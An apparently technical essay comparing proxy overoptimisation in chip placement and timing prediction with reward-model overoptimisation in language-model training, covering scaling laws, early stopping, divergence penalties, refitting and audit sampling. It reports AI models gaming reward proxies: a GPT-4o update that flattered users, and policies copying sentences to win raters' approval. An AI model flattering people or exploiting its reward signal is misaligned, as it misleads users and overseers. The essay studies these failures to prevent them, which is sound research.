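true quality = r × proxy score + √(1 − r²) × leftover

Across the original candidates, the leftover averages zero and is uncorrelated with the proxy. In the normal case, it also averages zero at every proxy score, including the highest. In other cases, it can be positive for middling scores and very negative at the top, where there are too few candidates to affect the correlation much. An optimiser that keeps only the top-scoring candidates then selects those whose leftover is lowest on average.

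In an example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a model writes three responses with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model's score is 0.6 times the quality, plus 0.4 for an irrelevant feature that only the rare response has, so the scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. Across the model's original output, score and quality have a correlation of 0.82. The table shows what happens when a developer maximises the score with a KL penalty of strength β.

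| β | Share of the rare response | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

True quality rises at first because the policy moves away from the mediocre second response, then falls as the policy shifts to the bad third one. The average score rises throughout. A test on 50 sampled responses would have missed the rare response more than a third of the time.

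Not every imperfect proxy produces this rise and fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which true quality can also improve steadily, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. The outcome depends on how the proxy's errors relate to the candidates the optimiser favours.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy. They define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and getting a policy that earns less true reward than the base policy. They observed this in simulations of traffic control, pandemic response and blood-sugar regulation, and in training a language model.

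They also prove that a policy must improve if it stays close enough to the base policy. Closeness here means the chi-squared divergence,

χ² = Σ (policy(y) − base(y))² / base(y)

and the condition is that the proxy gain, in standard deviations, exceeds √((1 − r²) × χ²). For best-of-n, χ² equals (n − 1)² / (2n − 1). If the proxy scores are normally distributed, we can work out the lowest correlation that guarantees an improvement whatever the distribution of true quality.

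| Candidates (n) | Proxy gain | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.99 |

The correlation of 0.4, which was only inefficient in the normal case, can't guarantee an improvement even when the proxy is used to choose the best of just four candidates. These are worst-case figures, and most real proxies will do better. But they show how quickly a correlation measured before optimisation stops guaranteeing an improvement as the number of candidates grows. Even timing after global routing, which had an average rank correlation of 0.86 in Chen and Han's stage study, wouldn't guarantee one with 100 candidates.

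### Chip predictors outside their training data

Chen and Han used their timing predictor to refine macro positions, moving the macros in small steps in the direction that most improved the predicted timing. On one test circuit, they measured the real timing after global routing. WNS, expressed as a multiple of the result from OpenROAD's placer, improved from 0.82 to 0.76 over the first 20 steps, and the predictions followed it closely. After step 22, the real WNS got worse. Chen and Han attribute this to the layout leaving the range of the predictor's training data.

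The damage was small, with refinement runs of 10, 20, 30 and 50 steps ending at 0.79, 0.77, 0.76 and 0.77. The method returns the layout with the best predicted timing rather than the last one, which helps if the predicted timing also worsens outside the training range. If it kept improving there, the method would return a layout from too late in the run. Chen and Han chose 30 steps by comparing measured results on the same test circuit, so some of the protection came from real timing measurements.

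Giving the predictor more weight during placement itself had a similar effect. As the weight rose from 0.001 to 0.01, WNS on that circuit improved from 0.92 to 0.82, but at 0.05 it worsened to 0.90. A heavy weight on timing also worsens wirelength and spacing, so the predictor's errors may not explain the whole reversal.

A predictor can be applied to unfamiliar layouts even when no optimiser is pushing on it. On new DREAMPlace layouts of five circuits, the predictor's rankings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.77 with measured WNS. On layouts of the same circuits from OpenROAD's macro placer, the correlation was 0.61. If predicted and measured WNS were jointly normal, that drop would reduce the true gain from picking the predictor's top choice out of 100 layouts from about 2.0 standard deviations to 1.6. The predictor remained useful, but a test on DREAMPlace layouts alone would have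 overstated its value to someone using OpenROAD's placer.

EGGPlacer's heat model had a larger error. Thermal simulation is too slow to run at every step, so Zhou and colleagues trained a neural network on 1,200 simulated layouts. They took 200 from DREAMPlace and earlier versions of EGGPlacer, and made the other 1,000 by making small random shifts to the macros in those layouts. When they added thermal guidance to the analytical guidance, the network predicted an average fall of 1.020 °C in peak temperature. The simulator measured a fall of 0.278 °C, or 27% of the prediction.

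Regression under selection could produce such a shortfall by itself, but the pattern of errors suggests that the layouts had also moved away from the training data. Adding thermal guidance increased the network's average error when analytical guidance was on, with larger errors on 14 of the 20 circuits, but reduced the average error when analytical guidance was off. The network was apparently safe to optimise alone but became misleading when a second objective changed the layouts, a problem that a designer would miss by testing each proxy separately.

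Adding thermal guidance to analytical guidance raised the simulated peak temperature on at least eight of the 20 circuits, by up to 0.96 °C. Some of these increases are probably noise, because each figure averages only three random seeds. The average chip still got cooler, so this isn't overoptimisation in the full sense.

### Overoptimised reward models

The 2022 study by Gao and colleagues is the classic measurement of overoptimisation in reward models. Its GPT-3 models are long out of date, but researchers still use its method and formulas. Human labels would have cost too much, so the team used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the team used most of them to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the small models and scored the results with the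 gold model.

The gold score followed a different curve for each method of optimisation. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and count the starting policy's score as zero. Then

best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α and β are constants fitted separately for each method, and β is unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty. Setting the slope to zero gives the peaks:

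best-of-n: d = α / (2β), where R = α² / (4β)

reinforcement learning: d = exp(α/β − 1), where R = β × d

With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain from best-of-n peaks at d = 2, a divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing among about 150 responses. The gain disappears at d = 4, but reaching that point would take about 24 million responses. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gain from reinforcement learning peaks at d = 4.5 and disappears at d = 12. A long training run can reach such distances much more easily than best-of-n can, because each update starts from the policy changed by earlier updates.

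Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula from results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. That is much stronger evidence than fitting a curve to all the results afterwards. The reinforcement-learning formula is less satisfactory near the start of optimisation, where its slope is infinite.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and fell more slowly. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. A policy with five times as many parameters gained less from optimisation and peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning reached a much higher divergence than best-of-n for a similar improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard different methods have optimised.

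"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" interprets α as reflecting regression under selection, meaning that responses picked for their high scores tend to have been scored too high. It interprets β as mostly reflecting responses unlike the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

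The gold standard in this study was another model, which can also misjudge answers. In one example, the prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With 10 samples, best-of-n chose "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it chose a muddled answer about a tornado, which scored −0.34. With 30,000, it chose an answer about potholes, which scored 0.55, higher than the sponge. The curves therefore show how far answers depart from a larger model's preferences. If the proxy and gold models share errors, quality as people judge it could peak earlier than the gold score does.

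The pattern also appears in methods that don't train a separate reward model, such as direct preference optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too. The study again used a model, GPT-4, as the ground truth.

Newer models and kinds of reward have not removed the problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward came from rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. During training on medical questions, the gold score on a different set of questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240. By step 600 it had fallen, while the proxy had risen to 72%, so someone watching only the proxy would have thought the model was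 still improving. In a similar run on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. They treat the true rewards of responses as independent normal variables with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K,

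true gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. The logarithm appears because M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the best of m normal variables is at most about √(2 ln m) standard deviations above average. The data contain no information about responses outside the comparisons. If M = 100,000 and p = 0.01, the data limit the gain to 3.9 standard deviations, and raising K above 7.6 can't increase this limit. Doubling the data raises it by only about 4%.

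The experiments tested the effect of M using reward models of up to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, and one based on ln M explained 99.0%. With noisy labels, the ln M curve fitted slightly better. These results are good evidence that returns from data diminish quickly, but they hardly settle the exact formula. Developers can reasonably infer that the divergence budget should grow slowly with the data, but they can't calculate the budget from these results, because nobody knows p for a real policy and the experiments included neither human preferences nor policy training.

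Lambert's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model approve of nearly anything users told it. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which outweighed the main rewards. Offline tests looked good, and users who tried the new version preferred it. Expert testers thought it "felt off", but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. OpenAI released the update on April 25 and withdrew it three days later.

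Lambert distinguishes this kind of failure from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy can also get high scores from the reward model on new prompts, so holding back some prompts and scoring them with the same reward model won't detect the problem.

### Stopping early

The simplest remedy is to stop before true quality falls. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) derives a stopping rule that needs no measurements of true reward during training. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, and any reward corresponds to a direction. An optimiser moves in the proxy's direction until it hits a face, then slides along that face. If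 the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90°, both rewards rise until the optimiser hits the face, but the true reward may fall after it changes direction.

Suppose the proxy points due east and the true reward points somewhere within 50° of east. The optimiser hits a face that turns it 60° towards the south. The proxy still improves, at cos 60° = 0.5 of its full rate. But if the true reward points 50° north of east, its direction is now 110° from the direction of travel, so the true reward is falling. Under the rule, the optimiser stops once the proxy's rate of improvement drops below sin 50° = 0.77 of its full rate, so it would stop here.

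The same rule would also stop if the true reward pointed 50° south of east, only 10° from the new direction, and so would miss a real improvement. In tests on small simulated environments, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The rule prevented every one of these drops, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment, which is a large loss when most runs would have been fine without it.

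The rule also needs a reliable upper limit for the angle, because the guarantee fails if the real angle is larger. Chen and Han measured something close to this angle on five circuits by moving each finished layout in 100 random directions and recording the change in timing. For WNS, the predicted best direction had an average cosine of 0.53 with the true one, which corresponds to an angle of about 58°. At that angle, the rule would stop refinement while predicted timing was still improving at 85% of its full rate. The guarantee wouldn't carry over anyway, because timing is not a linear function of macro positions.

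Measuring the ground truth during optimisation avoids the need for an angle, and chip designers often have time to do it. Measuring timing after global routing takes 0.20 hours per layout, so doing it at every fifth step of a 30-step refinement takes 1.2 hours. Human judgments of a language model take much more work. Telling a 53% win rate from an even split takes about 1,100 comparisons, so comparing each of ten checkpoints with the next would take almost 10,000. Prediction-powered inference could reduce that number, but each checkpoint would still need its own labels.

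Early stopping on true measurements also needs those measurements to be precise. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each measured score has a standard error of 2 points, the checkpoint with the highest score will appear about 3 points better than it is. This is regression under selection again, now in the ground-truth measurements. A developer should collect fresh labels for the chosen checkpoint before reporting how good it is.

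Lambert describes a warning system that takes fewer resources. Anthropic split its preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimised a policy against one model and scored it with both. If the scores diverge, the developer has good reason to stop, but even if they agree, the policy may still be exploiting an error both models learned from similar data.

### Limiting the distance from a reference

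Lambert describes the KL penalty as the main remedy in practice for language models. But Gao and colleagues found that it acted much like early stopping. At a given divergence, policies trained with the penalty had no higher gold scores than policies trained without it. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings, but the result is a reason to doubt that the penalty does more than slow the policy's divergence.

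KL divergence may also be the wrong distance. Suppose training raises the probability of a rare response from 0.01% to 10%. The KL divergence is only about 0.6, roughly that of best-of-4, but the chi-squared divergence is about 100. A chi-squared penalty is therefore much stricter about responses that the reference policy almost never wrote, for which the correlation gives the least assurance. Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two penalties in four realistic settings, including language-model training. The chi-squared penalty often achieved higher true reward, and its results depended less on the penalty's strength. They also recommend applying it to the situations a policy reaches as well as to its individual actions.

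Macro placement has no standard reference policy, but EGGPlacer's diffusion model comes close to being one. The model has learned a distribution over plausible layouts, and guidance is meant to multiply each layout's probability by exp(−γ × cost), where γ sets the guidance strength and the cost combines the wirelength, overlap and temperature terms. The resulting distribution has the same form as the best policy under a KL penalty, with the diffusion model as the reference. EGGPlacer only approximates this distribution, using short local searches.

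The thermal network still overstated its benefit. One likely reason is that the diffusion model was trained on 40,000 synthetic circuits, while the thermal network was trained on other layouts of the 20 real circuits. EGGPlacer can therefore stay near the diffusion model's layouts without staying near the data on which the thermal network is accurate. Zhou and colleagues suggest a trust region, which limits how far optimisation may move from the region where the network is well calibrated. They also suggest using the network's uncertainty and retraining it on optimised layouts.

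A distance limit thus needs a reference on which someone has tested the proxy, and a distance measure that grows as the proxy becomes unreliable. Such a measure is hard to define for chip layouts, because moving one macro a few micrometres can close a wiring channel, while mirroring the whole layout may have very little effect. Any limit also rules out good candidates far from the reference. For example, a search confined to layouts like those of Google's placer might never have found the human expert's layout of BlackParrot, which had the best TNS.

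### Letting the ground truth choose

In the normal case with r = 0.4, the candidate the proxy ranks highest out of 100 has a true gain of 1.0. If a designer instead measures the true quality of the proxy's top five and keeps the best, the expected gain nearly doubles, to about 1.9. Measuring five random candidates and keeping the best would gain only 1.2.

Using the ground truth to choose among the proxy's top candidates works only if at least one of them is good. When optimisation has gone too far, the top five may all share the same flaw, and designers can then only pick the least bad. They can reduce this risk by saving candidates from several points in the optimisation. In the medical run in *Rubric Dropout*, the peak came at step 240. Checkpoints from the last 100 steps would have missed it, but checkpoints saved every 100 steps would have included one close to it.

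The final evaluation must also be separate from the optimisation and cover whatever the optimiser might have sacrificed. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends held-out human judgments, adversarial prompts and safety tests in addition to the reward model's score. Chip designers have an advantage because they can reject every finalist at signoff. A language-model developer can get part of that protection by including the current model among the finalists and keeping it unless a new one is clearly better. In the GPT-4o case, a comparison based on users' preferences would still have favoured the update, so the developer would also need to be able to reject a model for failing a separate test.

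## Refitting the proxy to new ground-truth measurements

Stopping early and staying close to a reference both leave the proxy's errors in place. Designers can instead try to correct them by measuring some of the optimiser's candidates and refitting the proxy to the results. Chip researchers have studied this closely for timing estimates, including how soon a correction goes out of date. Developers refit reward models to new human comparisons, which also helps, but they find it harder to tell which of the model's mistakes they have fixed.

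### The Golden Timer eXtension

*A Deep Learning Methodology to Proliferate Golden Signoff Timing* (Han, Kahng and colleagues, 2014) introduced the Golden Timer eXtension (GTX), which uses one timing tool's report to predict another's. Even two signoff timers can differ by more than 100 picoseconds on the same path, and a team may not be able to afford the "golden" tool it treats as the standard. Licences forbid reverse-engineering, so GTX has to learn the difference from examples.

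GTX divides the difference into parts. Each stage of a path is a cell driving a wire, and the signal must settle at the end of the path slightly before the clock arrives, by an interval called the setup time. GTX first predicts the golden tool's setup times, cell delays and wire delays from the other tool's values. It then predicts each stage:

golden stage delay ≈ f(other tool's stage delay, predicted cell delay, predicted wire delay)

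The last step fits another model, because adding up the corrected delays would also add up their errors. This model predicts the path's slack from the other tool's slack and from how much the predicted delays vary along the path.

Han and colleagues judged GTX mainly by the range of its errors, the largest minus the smallest. Adding a constant correction to every slack would not change this range. On 45-nanometre designs, with interference between neighbouring wires included, GTX cut the range for path slack from 139.3 to 21.1 picoseconds. For differences between a signoff timer and the timer inside a design tool, the usual proxy, it cut the range from 162.8 to 23.1 picoseconds.

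The researchers used artificial circuits for training because design software tends to produce circuits that use the middle of a cell library's delay tables, so real designs contain little evidence about the extremes. They generated chains of cells with chosen lengths, signal slopes, cell sizes and wire resistances, and kept the real designs for validation and testing. Measuring the 702 cells they used (397 at 28 nanometres and 305 at 45) took almost five days on an eight-core server, but they only had to do it once.

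A new design may still contain cells or wiring unlike anything in the training set. For this case, Han and colleagues propose a loop that adds to the training set every observation from the new design whose error exceeds a threshold, such as 10 picoseconds. The loop then refits the models and tests them on all the data from the new design. They tried this on a chip made of five copies of a JPEG encoder, with a tighter clock than the single encoder they had already used. In under three hours, the number of outliers fell from 407 to 26 and the range of slack errors fell from 89.2 to 36 picoseconds.

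The 26 is probably too optimistic a forecast for the next design, because the final test included the observations that had just been added to the training set, and the new chip was closely related to an old one. The loop also needs the golden tool's result for every path it checks, because nobody knows which errors exceed 10 picoseconds until they have measured them. This is practical for timing, where one run of the tool covers thousands of paths.

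### How corrections go out of date

Major timing tools change about twice a year, and the discrepancies between them change too. After an update, some of the old training labels no longer match the golden tool's output. Adding a few new examples won't correct those labels, so the team also has to rerun the tool on the old circuits.

An optimiser can make a correction obsolete much sooner. *Learning-Based Approximation of Interconnect Delay and Slew in Signoff Timing Tools* (Kahng, Kang and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with a 50-picosecond clock. A fast timer reports a slack of −3 picoseconds at the end of a path and the signoff timer reports −10, so the designer stores an offset of −7. The optimiser then speeds up one gate, and a different path becomes the slowest. The fast timer now reports +5, which the offset corrects to −2, but the signoff timer reports −8.

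Storing an offset for each gate avoids the error. The fast timer estimates delays of 10 and 35 picoseconds for the two gates on the new path. Adding their offsets of 8 and 5 gives 18 and 40, so the corrected slack is 50 − 58 = −8 picoseconds. On one test circuit with 5% of its cells changed, correcting delays and arrival times instead of slack reduced the largest error from 105 to 7 picoseconds.

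Even these offsets need refreshing. The table gives the results for one circuit when the optimiser called the signoff timer at different intervals.

| Cells changed between signoff runs | Average slack error (ps) | Relative running time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.37 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 2.54 | 0.85 |
| 15% | 4.43 | 0.78 |
| 30% | 6.25 | 0.69 |

On one circuit, recalibrating half as often cut the running time by 15% with almost no loss of accuracy. On a second circuit, the same change nearly doubled the average error, from 0.63 to 1.13 picoseconds, so designers can't assume that one recalibration interval suits every circuit.

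More examples won't make a proxy accurate if its inputs lack necessary information. In *SI for Free*, Kahng, Luo and Nath used GTX's wire-delay model to predict delays with interference from reports that ignored interference. The model wasn't designed for this conversion, and its predictions were wrong by up to 60 picoseconds. A new model with additional inputs, such as when signals arrive on neighbouring wires, reduced the largest error to 5.2 picoseconds.

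They also found that the worst outlier depends on the operating conditions. At a clock period of 1.0 nanoseconds, ignoring interference changed a path's slack by at most 81 picoseconds. At 0.8 nanoseconds, the largest change was 143 picoseconds, on a path where it had been 49 picoseconds at the slower clock. A designer who refitted only to the worst paths at 1.0 nanoseconds could easily have left that path out.

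### Correcting global-route timing

In *A Machine Learning Approach to Improving Timing Consistency* (2023), Chhabria, Jiang and colleagues tried to correct the timing error that remains after global routing. A linear correction to the wire delays was not good enough, because the best slope and offset differed between designs and between OpenROAD and a commercial flow. One wire that had to detour between two macros was 30% longer than the direct distance, and its final delay differed from the global-route estimate by 199%.

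They therefore trained a model made of many small decision trees, whose inputs included half-perimeter wirelength, congestion and the share of the area blocked by macros. The average error in path delay fell from 2.50% to 1.11% of the clock period. They then gave the corrected delays to the OpenROAD step that resizes gates and adds buffers before detailed routing. Worst slack in the finished layout improved in 13 of 15 cases and stayed the same in the other two. In the commercial flow it improved in 10 of 15. These results are more convincing than the smaller prediction error because an optimiser using the corrected proxy produced better layouts.

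The test was fairly easy for designs with macros. The researchers had only three in one technology and two in the other, so they trained on the test designs at different packing densities. The correction was less accurate outside its training conditions. For one processor, the wire-delay error was 0.84% at the clock period used in training and 3.35% at a period 16% shorter, which was still below the uncorrected error of 5.61% at that shorter period.

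More varied training data sometimes made the model worse. On a JPEG encoder without macros, a model trained on designs both with and without macros had an error of 8.4%, compared with 4.1% for one trained only on designs without them. Neither model was trained on the encoder.

Several newer predictors work from earlier design stages. *E2ESlack* (2025) estimates slack before routing. Its WNS and TNS are comparable to the post-routing results, and it runs up to 23 times faster. *Hybrid ML for Lightweight Pre-Route Delay Estimation in Open-Source IC Design* (2026) combines a decision tree with linear regression because a single straight line fits pre-routing delays poorly.

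Refitting can also take little data. *TimingLLM* (2026) predicts timing from the code that describes a circuit. To adapt it to a new cell library or corner, its developers refit only a small final component on 1,000 labelled modules, compared with 60,000 in their full dataset. Hu and Kahng describe another predictor that reached 95% accuracy on unseen designs after 15 additional samples. All the designs were variants of one processor, so an unrelated chip might need many more samples.

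The choice of samples matters as well as the number. *Critical Path Aware Timing-Driven Global Placement for Large-Scale Heterogeneous FPGAs* (2025) describes a programmable-chip timing model trained mostly on data from uncongested areas. The model underestimated delays in congested areas, where the slowest paths tend to run. Its average error for the slowest path was 8.3%, compared with 4.4% for the commercial tool Vivado. A purely random sample can have the same weakness, so it is worth looking for large errors deliberately.

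### Fresh human comparisons

For a reward model, recalibration means sampling responses from the current policy, asking people to compare them and retraining on the answers. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues did this throughout policy training in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They fitted the reward model before policy training and refitted it 19 times, each time starting again from the original language model and using every label collected so far. They had collected 75% of the additional labels by halfway through policy training.

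For summaries of Reddit posts, people preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time to one whose reward model was trained only on the original model's outputs. The fresh labels made no difference on two simpler tasks, which involved continuing a text in a given style. The researchers suggest those tasks need very little data.

Even so, the policies mostly copied whole sentences from the source, possibly because raters used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. Raters preferred these summaries to ones written by people, but not to the first three sentences of the text. When choosing the best of four summaries, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time and with the raters only 46% of the time. Refitting the reward model brought it closer to the raters' judgment, including any shortcuts they took.

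In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) paid more attention to the raters. They trained the raters, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored how often they agreed with the researchers. Raters and researchers agreed on 77% of pairs, while two researchers agreed on 73%. They also switched from continuous labelling to large batches, and retrained on all the accumulated data after each batch. The batches mixed summaries from the current policy with ones from the initial policy, human writers and other systems. People preferred the resulting policies' summaries to human-written ones, but we can't attribute the improvement to refitting because so much else changed at the same time.

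In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues had crowdworkers talk to updated models, then retrained on their choices. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), they and the developers of Meta's Llama 2 typically did this weekly. The new data contained many more high-scoring responses, which a reward model needs in order to distinguish good answers from very good ones. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models to ones trained on a fixed dataset. But the crowdworkers' ratings still didn't match the reward models' predictions, and Bai and colleagues worried that training makes a policy's responses less varied, which would narrow the data from later rounds.

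### What repeated rounds fix

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of refitting under controlled conditions. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter reward model labelled responses to 1,000 prompts in place of human raters. The policy had 410 million parameters and most of the proxy reward models had 70 million, which is very small by current standards.

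The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed over the rounds. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence passed about 200. With refitted reward models, the gold score stayed positive at high divergence. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth, whatever the researchers tried.

Training the reward model on the data from every round worked best. This could simply be because there was four times as much data, especially as 1,000 comparisons is very few. However, training on only the latest 1,000 also gave much better results than the first round, with the same amount of data, so the benefit must come partly from labelling the responses of a policy that had already optimised against a reward model.

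Refitting the reward model did not reliably repair a damaged policy. When Wolf and colleagues continued training the previous round's policy, its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Restarting from the original policy each time was the most robust choice, although it discards any progress from earlier rounds. Recovery is easier in chip design, where an optimiser can return to a saved layout and try again with corrected delays.

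Refitting more often isn't always better. In *Visualising Policy-Reward Interplay to Inform Zeroth-Order Preference Optimisation of Large Language Models* (2025), updating the reward after every 5% of the dataset made training unstable, while updating it after every 20% gave the policy time to learn from each version.

Extra rounds also can't compensate for a poor reward model. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) reports steady gains over three rounds when the ground-truth judge supplied the reward. The same online training with a reward model learned from preference data barely improved the policy.

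The basic procedure has changed little. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes sampling two responses from the current policy, adding the preference between them to a growing dataset and refitting. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) criticises this sampling as passive, because only the policy's randomness determines which responses people see. A response the policy rarely writes will probably get no label until training has made it common.

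### Flagged cases and audit samples

GTX's loop adds the cases with large errors to the training set. A reward model's developer can't copy this directly, because finding those errors would require human labels for every pair. The developer can instead have people label only suspicious pairs, such as those on which two reward models disagree. Choosing pairs this way is sensible for training but gives a poor measure of error.

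Suppose the current policy produces 10,000 pairs of responses, and the developer flags 1,000 of them. People label some of the flagged pairs, and the developer refits the reward model. The true numbers of pairs in the wrong order, which the developer doesn't know, are as follows.

| | Pairs | Wrong before refitting | Wrong after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 300 (30%) | 100 (10%) |
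| Not flagged | 9,000 | 450 (5%) | 450 (5%) |
| All | 10,000 | 750 (7.5%) | 550 (5.5%) |

Measured only on flagged pairs, the error rate appears to be 30%, four times the true rate. Refitting also appears to have removed two-thirds of the errors, when it removed just over a quarter. The 450 errors that remain outside the flagged group are confident ones. For example, if both reward models overrate long answers, they agree and nothing gets flagged. Another round of flagging would miss the same errors, and the policy would keep learning from them.

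A random audit sample from all 10,000 pairs would reveal the problem. Of 400 random pairs, the reward model would get about 30 wrong before refitting, including about 18 from the unflagged group. The estimated error rate would have a margin of about 2.6 percentage points, but the developer could still detect a 2-point improvement by scoring the same 400 pairs with both versions of the reward model. If refitting corrects 200 of the 10,000 pairs and breaks none, about eight of the 400 will change, all for the better. Eight changes in the same direction would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

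The audit pairs have to stay out of the refitting data, at least until developers have compared the refitted reward model with the old one. Ziegler and colleagues labelled a steady stream of samples to check how often the current policy beat the original one, then added them to the reward model's training set. This uses each label twice without biasing the check on the policy that wrote the samples, but those labels can no longer show whether the refitted reward model is better than the old one. Developers also need new audit pairs for each round, because pairs sampled from an earlier policy measure the reward model's errors on that policy's responses.

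Human error causes a further difficulty that GTX doesn't have. If the golden timer disagrees with GTX by 50 picoseconds, GTX is wrong by definition. Suppose instead that raters choose the worse response 10% of the time, at random, and the reward model is wrong on 7.5% of pairs. They will disagree on

7.5% × 0.9 + 92.5% × 0.1 = 16% of pairs

and the rater will be the one at fault in 58% of these cases. Copying GTX's rule and giving extra weight to every disagreement would mostly teach the reward model the raters' mistakes. If the developer asks a second person and keeps only the pairs on which both people disagree with the reward model, the share of real errors rises from 42% to 87%. This doesn't help if both raters use the same shortcut, such as rewarding copied sentences.

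Artificial examples are harder to design for reward models than for circuits. A cell library's tables have known limits, so Han and colleagues could generate circuits that reached them. Nobody has a comparable list of the ways a response can be extreme. Developers can still write some obviously extreme responses, such as very long, flattering or confidently false answers, and have people compare them with ordinary ones before a policy learns to produce them. Stiennon and colleagues made a useful start by testing their reward model on altered summaries, but the random audit is still needed to find failures that nobody thought of.

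### Recording versions

A timing correction applies to particular releases of two tools, one cell library, one analysis mode and a range of clock periods. Human comparisons also depend on how they were collected, so developers should record which policy generated the responses, the prompts and sampling settings, who rated the responses, when, and under what instructions. Otherwise they won't know which labels to discard when one of these conditions changes.

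Pooling data from every round can cause problems when the labelling standard changes. In the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, the same gold model supplied all the labels, so old comparisons remained correct. But if a company tells its raters in March to stop penalising short answers, its February labels will still penalise them, and including those labels will pull the reward model back towards the old standard. The company could measure how much judgments have changed by having its current raters repeat a few hundred old comparisons.

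Reward scores also need a fixed reference point, because each refit can shift their overall level, and scores from different versions then can't be compared. Stiennon and colleagues set the average score of the human-written summaries to zero after training. With this convention, a policy that scores 1.5 under one version and 0.9 under the next has dropped relative to the same human summaries.

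## Adding safety margins for the proxy's error

Refitting makes a proxy's error smaller but doesn't remove it. Chip designers allow for the remaining error with a guardband, a safety margin that a design must clear on the fast measurement. For timing, the rule is

accept a path if fast slack ≥ margin

where the margin comes from past differences between the fast timer and the signoff timer.

### Setting the margin from a list of errors

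Suppose a designer runs both timers on 40 paths and subtracts each signoff slack from the fast slack. A positive result is an optimistic error, meaning that the path has less time to spare than the fast timer reported. Twenty of the errors are optimistic. In picoseconds, they are

1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 12, 14, 17, 21, 38

To cover 95% of them, the designer takes the 19th, so the margin is 21 picoseconds. A path with a fast slack of +15 picoseconds needs more work, while one with +25 passes. If the error on the second path is 38 picoseconds, that path is actually 13 picoseconds late. Covering that case too would nearly double the margin, to 38 picoseconds.

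A margin equal to the 19th smallest of 20 past errors covers 95% of those errors, but it is less likely to cover the next one. If the next optimistic error comes from the same distribution, the chance that it is no larger than the kth smallest of n past errors is k/(n + 1), which here is 19/21, or about 90%. To cover 95% of new errors with only 20 past ones, the designer has to use the largest, 38. With 200 past errors, the 191st smallest is enough.

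A chip also has many paths. Suppose 100 of them barely clear the margin, and each has a 2.5% chance of an error larger than the margin. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 pass signoff is about 8%. The margin reduces the number of late violations, but the team still has to run signoff.

### The cost of a wrong margin

When the margin is too small, signoff finds violations in a layout that seemed finished, and the team has to repair it and repeat the analysis. Kahng reports that getting a design to meet its timing can take up to 60% of design time. When the margin is too large, the tools speed up paths that were already fast enough by enlarging gates, shielding wires from their neighbours and swapping in faster cells that leak more current. These changes use more area and power, and they can keep a design from ever meeting all its targets at once.

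In *Impact of Guardband Reduction On Design Outcomes*, Jeong, Kahng and Samadi (2009) measured how an overlarge margin hurts a design. Their guardband covers variation in manufacturing, voltage and temperature rather than a timer's error, but like a margin for timer error, it makes the tools speed up paths. They narrowed the gap between best-case and worst-case delays step by step, rerunning the design flow each time.

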